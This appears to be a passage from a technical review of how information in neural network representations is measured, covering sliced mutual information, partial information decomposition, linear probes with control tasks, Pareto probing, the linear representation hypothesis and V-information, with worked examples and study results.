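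Effective information is also more a measure of what the network uses than of what can be decoded. Achille and colleagues contrast it with the information that a hypothetical decoder could extract. If the network's predictions didn't depend on a sentence's nesting depth, the effective information could leave out that depth even if it were easy to decode from a layer.

### Averaging over random projections

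Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, wanted a measure that remains practical when representations contain thousands of numbers. They project each variable onto a random direction, which reduces it to a single number, calculate the mutual information between the two numbers, and average over many pairs of directions:

SI(X;Y) = average over θ and φ of I(θᵀX; φᵀY)

If Y is already a single number, this becomes the average of I(θᵀR; Y) over directions θ. They prove that the measure is zero only when the variables are independent. The measure can also increase when a network processes its input, because processing can make a typical projection more informative. Several later papers took this as a sign that the measure favours information that is easy to extract linearly.

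A simple case casts doubt on that. Let R consist of two independent standard normal numbers, S and N, and let Y equal S. A projection halfway between the two axes carries half a bit of information about Y. If the network shrinks N to a tenth of its size, the same projection carries 3.3 bits, even though a linear probe could read S exactly in both cases by ignoring N. The problem grows with the number of dimensions. If R has 4,096 independent standard normal entries and Y equals one of them, a linear probe can read Y perfectly, but a random projection carries less than a thousandth of a bit about it on average.

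Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, make this criticism in general form. They take two vectors of d numbers each, with matching entries correlated and everything else independent. As the vectors approach exact copies of each other, their mutual information goes to infinity, but their sliced mutual information never exceeds 3/(d − 1) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Replacing every entry of each vector with that vector's first entry destroys most of the information but increases the sliced mutual information. They conclude that slicing gives higher values to redundant representations, as adding noise did in the example of the repeated bits.

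The main choice is the number of dimensions to keep. *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (2022) extends the definition to k-dimensional projections, which preserve more of the original, though Semenenko and colleagues show that in their example the measure still shrinks towards zero as d grows. Slicing is still used for large problems. *InfoAtlas* (2026) averages 32 five-dimensional projections and warns that slicing can miss some kinds of dependence. Taking the best direction instead of the average would solve the 4,096-entry example, but it amounts to choosing a family of decoders that apply any function to one linear projection.

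Slicing doesn't remove the original problem for text. There are only countably many sentences, so if their representations are distinct, almost every direction projects them to distinct numbers. Each of these projections identifies the sentence, so the exact sliced information about Y equals the full mutual information. Any difference between layers would have to come from the estimator's limited precision or data.

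### Splitting information among neurons

Blurring is not the only way to look for structure that mutual information misses. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, ask how many neurons someone has to observe at once to obtain an average piece of information. They divide I(Y;R) into pieces Π_α, according to which groups of neurons provide each one. If m(α) is the smallest number of neurons that reveals a piece, the representational complexity is

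C = (1/I(Y;R)) Σ_α Π_α m(α)

A value of 1 means that single neurons provide all the information. A one-hot code, with one neuron per label, scores exactly 1. Sixteen labels written as four-digit binary numbers score 1.67. An exclusive-or of two neurons scores 1.89, and the parity of three neurons scores 2.83. Unlike binning, the score therefore distinguishes representation A, which scores close to 2, from B, which should score about 1 because its third entry provides the whole bit.

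Ehrlich and colleagues avoided infinite information by limiting each neuron to four or eight values during both training and analysis. In 20 networks that recognised handwritten digits, C fell from one hidden layer to the next and also fell during training. The networks were spreading the same kind of information over fewer neurons at a time, as one would expect if they were making the digit easier to read.

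The definition depends on the rule for deciding when two neurons provide the same information, and researchers have proposed several rival rules. The exclusive-or scores 1.89 instead of 2 because of the rule chosen here. A bigger obstacle is the number of pieces, which is 7,579 for five neurons and more than 7.8 million for six. Treating groups of neurons as single units gives bounds on C, but if a layer of 4,096 neurons were divided into five groups, the upper bound would be more than 800 times the lower one.

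Counting neurons also leaves out what the decoder must do with them. Suppose N is a random whole number from 0 to 99, Y is 0 or 1, and two neurons hold N + Y and N. Either neuron alone reveals almost nothing about Y, but a linear probe can recover Y by subtracting the second from the first. Conversely, a single neuron with sixteen levels might encode nouns as even levels and verbs as odd ones. That neuron is enough to tell nouns from verbs, so C is 1, but a linear probe does little better than chance.

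### Whether the arbitrary choices are a defect

In January 2025, several AI safety researchers debated these repairs online. The researcher who started the discussion considered them ad hoc, arguing that binned estimates depend heavily on the bins and mix up information with geometry, that the weight-based measures rest on questionable assumptions, and that studying only noisy networks ignores that deterministic ones work. The researcher also objected that mutual information can't be used to distinguish a trained reversible network from a random one.

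One reply was that the question is incomplete until one specifies A, B and C in I(A;B|C), the information between A and B given C. For example, the information between the third and eighth tokens of a language model's answer, given the prompt and the weights, is neither infinite nor trivial, because the model picks its tokens at random. The same is true of the information between a network's outputs on two prompts, given the training data but not the weights, which one could in principle calculate by averaging over many training runs. The value becomes trivial only when, given C, nothing is still random except the input to a reversible function.

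This resolves the mathematical difficulty, but the researcher who opened the discussion doubted that it answered the original question. Averaging over training runs describes a collection of networks, and a mechanism present in one may be absent from another. Another participant defended random weights, arguing that one can choose how far they vary. A "tempered" distribution gives more probability to weights with a lower loss, and its temperature controls how strongly it favors them. At a suitable temperature, samples close to the trained weights would mostly resemble the network under study. The same participant cautioned that even nearby weights might not preserve a particular feature, so one might have to require that feature explicitly. The choice of temperature, like that of β, also has to be justified.

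A further argument favoured binning. A reversible function g leaves mutual information unchanged, but it does change differential entropy:

h(g(R)) = h(R) + E[log₂ |det J|]

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives, which describes how much g stretches or squeezes the space around each point. Squeezing a single number to an eighth of its range lowers its entropy by three bits. Features that a network has squeezed together are harder to tell apart, and they are also the ones that fall into the same bin. The researcher who had called binning ad hoc accepted that it might capture something real after all.

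In the two-weight network, squeezing the middle value had no effect on the output, because the next weight stretched it out again. A linear probe can do the same. Squeezing makes information harder to read only if the reader has limited precision. For example, when von Strauss rounded representations to 4 bits, some prompts became indistinguishable. The bin width is not arbitrary in that case, because it describes the precision of an actual reader.

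## The view that a simple decoder with controls is enough

Noise and bins limit how precisely a decoder can read a representation. Most probing research instead limits what the decoder can compute, usually to weighted sums. This gives a sensible answer in the exclusive-or example, where a linear probe can read Y perfectly from representation B but not from A. The answer also stays the same when a representation is rescaled. But researchers still need a reason to stop at weighted sums and a way to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself.

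### Why Alain and Bengio chose linear probes

Alain and Bengio start from the data-processing inequality, which implies that later layers can't add information about what a photograph shows. Entropy therefore can't explain what those layers are for. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a page of hexadecimal code for the image. They say the code contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who had to escape the lion.

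They chose linear probes because the last step of an image classifier is itself linear. The earlier layers have to turn the image into something that a weighted sum can sort into categories, and a linear probe measures how well a given layer's output can already be sorted this way. Training directly pushes only the last layer towards linear separability, so any that appears in the middle of the network is a by-product. Linear probes are also easy to train well. Minimising their cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, whereas a larger probe may score badly just because it was trained badly.

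In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the input got 99 percent of validation images wrong. The error was 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at every block but one. Some of this drop occurred because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel into a single number, which left three numbers for the raw photograph and 2,048 for the last blocks. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 percent across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the later layers did make the categories easier to decode.

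Linear separability can improve with depth even in an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layers reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training. An improvement in separability with depth is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the improvement in an untrained copy of the network.

### Decoding from the retina

The neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox had already made a similar argument about the brain in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007). They describe each glimpse of a face as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries signals out of the eye. As the face turns or the light changes, the point moves over a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces don't cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The retina therefore contains the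 information needed to tell the faces apart, but no flat boundary can separate the two surfaces.

A decoder with no limits could do the untangling itself and recognise faces from the retina. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina" and that success would not mean the retina recognises objects. A linear decoder can't do the untangling. It also does roughly what one neuron can do, which is add up weighted inputs and fire if the total is high enough. If a linear decoder can read something from a brain region, a neuron that receives signals from enough of the region could read it too. Neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit".

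Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this view. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews studies of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In these studies, weighted sums over a few hundred neurons identified objects accurately even when their position or size changed. The same method did worse on earlier stages, even though the inferior temporal cortex gets its information about the image from them.

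Limiting the decoder to weighted sums isn't enough on its own. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine training a linear decoder on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog. Even with recordings from the retina, the decoder would work on new responses to the same two pictures, because any two pictures produce different patterns there. Using more pictures doesn't solve this, since a decoder with one weight per neuron can also overfit a larger set. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the decoder has to work on animals it wasn't trained on. Part-of-speech probes have the same weakness, because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences.

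The analogy with neurons also has limits. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky consider linear readout a reasonable stand-in in many cases, but they point out that the branches of a single neuron can compute nonlinear functions, and so can most of the steps between a language model's layers. A linear decoder may therefore be too weak. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises the opposite problem, that an unconstrained decoder may carry out computations that no later brain region performs. In *Beyond linear regression* (2022), Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues argue that the right limit depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether an early or a late layer of a network better matches a brain region needs a limited mapping, because a flexible one could turn the early layer into the late one. There is no reason to limit the mapping if the goal is to predict which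 patients will develop Alzheimer's disease. *Beyond linear regression* recommends estimating how complex a mapping is instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a way to test how much a probe can memorise. For English part of speech, with 45 possible tags, it works as follows:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary one tag at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones.
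2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" happens to draw the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb throughout the training and test data.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the random tags. This is the control task.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

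Because the random tags follow no rule, the probe has to memorise each word's tag and can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data. A selective probe does well on the real task but is bad at memorising.

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent. "Rank 10" means a linear probe must compress the representation into ten weighted sums before it scores the tags.

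| Probe | Size | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | unrestricted | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. Almost all of those units were unnecessary, since ten did nearly as well on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it hardly helped, and it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

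The case for the simplest probe was weaker on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their representations together through a weight matrix. It reached 89.0 percent accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9 percent with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang take the gap in accuracy as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the grammatical structure in ELMo, and they accept that a larger probe may sometimes be better.

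Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes that linear and nonlinear probes made in part-of-speech tagging. The nonlinear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged singular names ending in s as plural, as in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, producing a distinction that ELMo itself may not make. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

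### What selectivity measures

How well a probe learns a control task depends partly on the representation, even though the task is designed so that only the probe can learn it. The correct answer depends only on which word it is, so a lookup table solves the task, and the table is easier to learn if the representation makes word identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its representations. The method scored 74.48 percent on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. By this measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the representation lacks the information needed to predict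 them.

Hewitt and Liang's results show that control accuracy depends partly on the representation. The same linear probe had a control accuracy of about 76 percent on an untrained version of the network, 71 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65 percent on its second.

Controls affect comparisons between layers. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which leaves open which layer represents part of speech better. Selectivity rose because the control task became harder, while the real task became no easier. Suppose someone appended a one-hot vector identifying the word to every second-layer representation. A linear probe could read part of speech at least as well as before,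 but it could also learn the random tag of nearly every word in its training data, so selectivity would fall sharply. Selectivity therefore measures how much easier a property is to read than an arbitrary fact about the word, rather than how easy the property is to read.

Another complaint is that selectivity punishes memorisation, when memorising is part of knowing a language. No rule tells a learner that "the" is a determiner. This is a good reason not to rank representations by selectivity, but Hewitt and Liang offer it as a supplement to accuracy, mainly for choosing between probes. Between two probes with the same accuracy on the real task, it is reasonable to trust the one that is worse at memorising, and accuracy alone would not have revealed that 1,000 hidden units were far too many. (Voita and Titov later measured codelength on the same control tasks.)

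A more basic difficulty is deciding what makes a probe simple. ELMo represents each word with 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe of rank 10 needs 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 = 10,690 weights, ignoring constants. A probe with one hidden layer of ten units needs the same number. It differs only in setting negative values to zero halfway through, yet it scored 80.6 percent on the control task, compared with 64.0 for the linear probe. An unrestricted linear probe has 46,080 weights, more than four times as many, but scored 71.2, so it is more complex than the hidden-layer probe by number of weights but simpler by ability to memorise.

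### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel had led the argument for the best available decoder, but later in 2020 Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argued in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone is enough to judge a representation. As explained earlier, the most accurate probe measures what is in the sentence instead of the representation. If only simplicity counts, the best representation of a word is usually a one-hot vector, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity.

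They therefore train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot the accuracy of each against its complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes together form the representation's Pareto frontier. If one representation's frontier lies above another's everywhere, the property is easier to read from it at every level of complexity. Frontiers can also cross. To get a single number, the paper uses the area under the frontier, which it calls the Pareto hypervolume:

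PH = ∫ a(c) dc, from c = 0 to c_max

where a(c) is the highest accuracy of any probe with complexity c or less. The area is finite only if complexity has an upper limit. The paper recommends always publishing the curve along with the number.

The paper measures complexity in several ways. For linear probes, it uses the rank of the weight matrix W and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and roughly describes how large the matrix is. Adding λ times the nuclear norm to the training loss and varying λ produces probes ranging from very simple to unrestricted. For probes of any architecture, the paper shuffles the labels of the training data and records how many the probe can memorise. This resembles a control task, but the score comes from the training data and each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, so the probe can't succeed by memorising one label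 per word. Another version also shuffles the words.

On part of speech, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues again blame the task for this strange result, since a dictionary built from the training labels already gets 86 percent of English words right. They recommend a harder test, dependency parsing, in which a probe predicts how all the words in a sentence depend on one another. When complexity was measured by memorisation, BERT's hypervolume for English parsing was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

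The complexity measures may also have contributed to the strange results. The nuclear norm depends on scale. If every number in a representation is ten times larger, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and its nuclear norm is a tenth as large. The experiments trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe but kept all other representations fixed. The one-hot vectors could therefore grow while the probe's weights shrank, which would make their probes look simpler than they were. Measuring complexity by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels has a different bias. FastText gives every occurrence of "love" the same vector, so no probe can learn a different random label for each one, whereas BERT gives each occurrence its own vector. The same probe can therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText.

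The area also depends on how complexity is scaled on the horizontal axis. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and probes on one representation reach 80 percent at any complexity, while probes on another reach 60 percent below 0.5 and 95 percent above it. The areas are 0.80 and 0.775, so the first representation has the larger area. Squaring the complexity scores keeps the probes in the same order but moves the jump to 0.25, which raises the second area to 0.86 and reverses the ranking. The frontiers are more reliable than the area, because squaring doesn't change whether one lies above the other.

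Pimentel and colleagues say that evaluating a probe's complexity is "a very open problem". Complexity can describe a whole family of probes or a single trained one, and it can refer to what a probe can compute or to what training tends to find. For example, a limit on rank rules out some functions, while a penalty on the nuclear norm only makes some functions less likely to emerge from training. These different kinds of complexity can order the same probes differently.

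### Whether language models store features linearly

Researchers would not need to choose among these measures if language models stored information in a form suited to linear probes. This makes the linear representation hypothesis attractive. In its best-known form, it holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In December 2025, Lee and colleagues counted 149 new papers from 2024 that used the term, and 447 from 2025.

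For the last layer there is a mathematical argument. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from the product of its final representation h and a fixed vector u for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

which is a weighted sum of the entries of h. Any property that comes down to a choice between two next words is therefore linearly readable from the last layer by construction. The argument doesn't extend to the layers before it, and those are where most experiments find that linear methods work best. One study of features such as truthfulness and sycophancy got its best results at the fifteenth of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem.

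Experiments have found linear representations of many features, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. But there are exceptions. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent numbers along a spiral when adding. In another study, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. This difference correlated with how often the two names occurred together in the training data. These exceptions refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly. The weak version, that they represent some features linearly, is hard to refute, since anyone can say that a counterexample is not one of those features.

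Whether a linear probe can read a property from a nonlinear arrangement depends on the property. If the days of the week are spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any single day from the other six. It can also separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But it can't separate Tuesday and Thursday from the rest, so a linear probe restricted to that circle could not learn which days begin with T.

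Lee and colleagues find that most papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it in order to justify linear methods. They propose replacing it with a claim that can fail. One fixes the model, the layer, the feature, the data and a tolerance ε, and calls the feature linearly represented if some weights W and b satisfy

E[loss(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

where y is the correct value of the feature and the average runs over the data. In this form the hypothesis can't justify using a linear probe, because a linear probe is how one would test it. Nor does it make controls unnecessary. With 4,096 numbers per representation, a linear probe can fit any assignment of two labels to 4,097 examples, except in special cases such as three points on a line. On a small fixed dataset, random labels would therefore pass the test as easily as real ones, and the claim means something only if the probe also succeeds on examples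 it was not trained on.

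## The view that information is relative to a family of decoders

A linear probe either meets a chosen error tolerance or it doesn't, which gives a testable claim but a coarse measure. Xu and colleagues instead measure the loss and allow any family of decoders, not just linear ones. They call the family V and the resulting measure predictive V-information. On this view, the amount of information a representation has about a property depends on the decoder family. The amount may differ between logistic regression and a small neural network, and it equals the mutual information when the decoders have no limits.

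### The definition

Each decoder f in V takes a representation r and returns a probability for every label, written f[r](y). It must also return probabilities when it receives an empty input, written ∅. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family can reach, first without the representation and then with it:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

Here "inf" is the infimum, the lowest value that decoders in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference between the two:

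I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a decoder in V can output a set of probabilities, V must contain a decoder that outputs the same probabilities whatever its input. Most probes meet this condition because setting their weights to zero makes their predictions constant.

Without optional ignorance, V-information could be negative. Suppose Y is a fair coin and V contains a single decoder, which assigns 50 percent to each outcome when it has no representation and otherwise predicts with 90 percent confidence that Y equals the first entry of R. If that entry is an unrelated coin flip, the decoder's loss is 1 bit without the representation and 1.74 bits with it, so the V-information is −0.74 bits. Adding a decoder that always assigns 50 percent to each outcome raises the V-information to zero. Xu and colleagues prove that with optional ignorance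 V-information is never negative, and that it is zero when the representation and the property are independent.

They also prove that enlarging V can never raise either V-entropy. It can still lower the V-information, because H_V(Y) may fall by more than H_V(Y|R) does. Suppose the label is whether a word is a noun, 90 percent of words are nouns, R is an exact copy of the label, and every decoder in V gives 99 percent probability to one of the two labels. The best loss is 0.68 bits without R and 0.01 bits with it, so the V-information is about 0.66 bits, although the label's entropy is 0.47 bits. V-information can't exceed the mutual information if V can match the overall frequency of each label, as any probe with an adjustable constant can, because H_V(Y) is then the ordinary entropy.

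### Mutual information and explained variance as special cases

If V contains every function, one of its decoders gives the true probabilities, so that decoder's KL divergence from the true probabilities is zero and V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, even the best decoder may have a KL divergence above zero. Pimentel and colleagues treat this divergence as an error in measuring the information, while Xu and colleagues treat it as information that the family can't use.

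The two views can therefore interpret the same experiment differently. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) remark in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that V-information is essentially the lower bound on mutual information that researchers often report anyway.

Another special case covers numerical properties, such as a city's latitude. Let each decoder return a normal distribution with a variance of ½, whose mean is a weighted sum of the representation's entries plus a constant. Its log loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, which gives

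I_V(R→Y) = Var(Y) − lowest mean squared error = Var(Y) × share of variance explained

The share of variance explained, R², is the usual score for linear regression. Because of the factor Var(Y), recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the V-information by 10,000, although the length is no easier to decode. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures how much text helps forecast time series, leaves out this factor and uses R².

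### The exclusive-or example with logistic regression

In the exclusive-or example, representation A consists of the bits X₁ and X₂, and representation B also includes Y, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Let V be logistic regression, the standard linear probe. Y is a fair bit, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit.

For A, the probe computes a score s = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + b for each row. With L(z) = log₂(1 + eᶻ), its loss is L(−s) when Y is 1 and L(s) when Y is 0. L is convex, so the average of its values at several points is at least its value at their average. The four points here are s₀₀, −s₀₁, −s₁₀ and s₁₁, where the subscripts give X₁ and X₂. They add up to zero, because s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₀₁ + s₁₀. Therefore

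H_V(Y|A) ≥ L(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit, so I_V(A→Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A has no V-information about Y, even though a linear probe can get three of the four rows right, an accuracy of 75 percent. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and b = −1, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 73 percent on three rows but only 5 percent on the fourth. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than predicting 50 percent every time. Accuracy and V-information can therefore give different impressions of the same representation.

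For B, the probe can put a weight of 2c on the third entry and set b to −c. The score is then c when Y is 1 and −c when Y is 0, so the loss is L(−c). This loss is about 0.01 bits when c is 5 and approaches zero as c grows. No finite weights make it exactly zero, which is why the definition uses an infimum. The infimum here is zero, so I_V(B→Y) is 1 bit.

Other families give different results, in bits:

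| Family V | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 0 | 0 |
| Any function of one entry | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic regression with X₁X₂ as an extra input | 1 | 1 |
| All functions | 1 | 1 |

The information available to functions of one entry of A is zero here, which is a standard result. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses exclusive-or as its main example of information that two variables provide only together.

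### How computation creates usable information

A program can turn A into B by computing Y from A and appending the answer. This raises the information usable by logistic regression from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. V-information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. Let X be an encrypted document, Y its topic, t the decryption program, and V a class of ordinary language-processing models. The encrypted and decrypted documents determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with the topic. For the models in V, however,

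I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

V-information, unlike mutual information, also depends on the direction of prediction. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If V contains every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the input of such a function has far more V-information about the output than the output has about the input.

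Processing can't create usable information if the decoders could have done the same processing. Suppose that for every decoder f in V, the combination "apply t, then f" is also in V. Then V can achieve on R any loss it can achieve on t(R), so t can't increase the V-information. For linear probes, multiplying a representation by a weight matrix therefore never makes a property easier to decode, but a nonlinear step can. A rise in linear V-information from one layer to the next is evidence that the network did processing that a linear probe could not do.

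An experiment on 20-frame videos of moving handwritten digits shows how V-information differs from mutual information. In one version, the digits moved according to fixed rules. Xu and colleagues note that every pair of frames then has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't show which frames are close together in time. V-information, with an image-generating network as V, still recovered the order of frames less than nine apart.

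*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole datasets instead of labels. It distinguishes the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, called epiplexity, from what that observer can't predict. A good pseudorandom generator, for example, computes its output from a short seed, but the output looks random to any polynomial-time observer without the seed. Computation can also produce learnable structure, such as the moving shapes that emerge from the simple rules of Conway's Game of Life.

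### How accurately a sample reveals V-information

Xu and colleagues estimate V-information by finding the decoders in V with the lowest average loss on N examples, with and without the representation, and subtracting. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate Î_V satisfies

|I_V(R→Y) − Î_V(R→Y)| ≤ 4ℛ_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

ℛ_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match N random signs. A flexible family can match random signs closely, so its low loss on the sample may not carry over to new examples. For many families, ℛ_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as does the second term, so four times as many examples halve the bound.

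The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from the joint distribution of representations and labels. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so most part-of-speech datasets don't strictly meet this requirement. The estimate must also use the best decoder in V for the sample. Training can find that decoder for logistic regression, but Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, point out that it isn't guaranteed to do so for a family as large as a language model's.

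Finally, every log-probability that a decoder in V assigns must lie between −B and B. Logistic regression with unlimited weights breaks this rule because it can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Limiting the scores in the exclusive-or example to between −5 and 5 satisfies the rule with a bound of about 5, and lowers the V-information of B by only 0.01 bits.

Even then, the bound is loose. With B = 5, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, more than twice BERT's estimated advantage over fastText on English parts of speech (0.16 bits). A million examples would reduce the term to 0.04 bits. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the bound can't by itself confirm the small differences that probing studies often report. The bound's advantage over mutual information is that it applies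 to representations with thousands of entries if V is simple enough.

### Measuring usable information for one example

V-information is an average, so it doesn't show which examples are easy. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for a single example:

PVI(r→y) = log₂ g′[r](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the best decoder with the representation and g is the best without it. PVI stands for pointwise V-information. To estimate it, they train one model with the inputs and another with empty inputs, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct label of a new example. The average over all examples is the V-information.

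In the earlier case, nouns and verbs are equally common and a single number matches the label 90 percent of the time. When the number matches, the best decoder raises the probability of the correct label from 50 to 90 percent, and the PVI is 0.85 bits. When it doesn't, the probability falls to 10 percent and the PVI is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information, because the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. A correct prediction can also have a negative PVI. If the correct label applies to 90 percent of examples and the decoder gives it a probability of 80 percent, the PVI is −0.17 bits.

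Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to study datasets, with the text itself in place of r and a whole language model, including all its weights, as V. On a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one of the hardest for BERT was "Cynthia chewed.", with a PVI of about −3.5 bits. It was labelled ungrammatical, which they judged to be wrong. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the PVIs of individual examples had correlations above 0.80 across four language models. On the grammar dataset, which had less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65.

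The same experiments showed that the estimate depends on how long a model is trained. Over ten passes through the SNLI training data, the estimated V-information on new examples rose and then fell to its lowest value for every model, while accuracy dropped only slightly from its peak. The models still chose mostly correct labels but were less certain of them. The usable information in the sentences couldn't have changed, so a researcher who stopped training at the wrong time would have underestimated it.

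Frey and Ethayarajh later applied the method to product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They measured how much information a listing's text contained about whether an AI agent would select the product. They found 0.143 bits more in listings created after ChatGPT's release, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. Measuring in bits let them compare the effect across models and settings.

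### Usable information during training

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, used a closely related measure to revisit the information bottleneck dispute. They trained a small neural network to decode a property from a layer, then subtracted the network's cross-entropy on new examples from the property's entropy, H(Y). This method does not require binning or adding noise.

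The first task came from neuroscience. A network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard, along with the colors of a left and a right target, one red and one green. It has to choose the target that matches the board's dominant color. The target colors swap sides at random, so the correct direction is the exclusive-or of the dominant color and the side with the red target. The network needs the dominant color to work out the direction but can discard the color afterward.

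The last layer of a five-layer network ended up with 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about color. Versions of the task with 10 and 20 colors gave similar results in a larger network. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network to report the color and then switched it to the direction task, it kept some of the color information and did worse on new examples.

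They then trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on photographs in ten categories, but labeled each one only by whether its category's number was odd or even. Usable information about the exact category rose early in training, then fell at around the hundredth pass through the data. This resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but here the bins used in their original method can't be the cause.

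However, the measurements show only what the small decoding network could no longer read. A more powerful decoder might have recovered some of the missing color or category information. The choice of decoder also hides part of what the checkerboard network did. A small neural network can compute an exclusive-or itself, and the usable information about direction was high at every layer of the five-layer network. A linear decoder would have been better for showing where the exclusive-or became easy to read.

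### Comparing two representations through V-information

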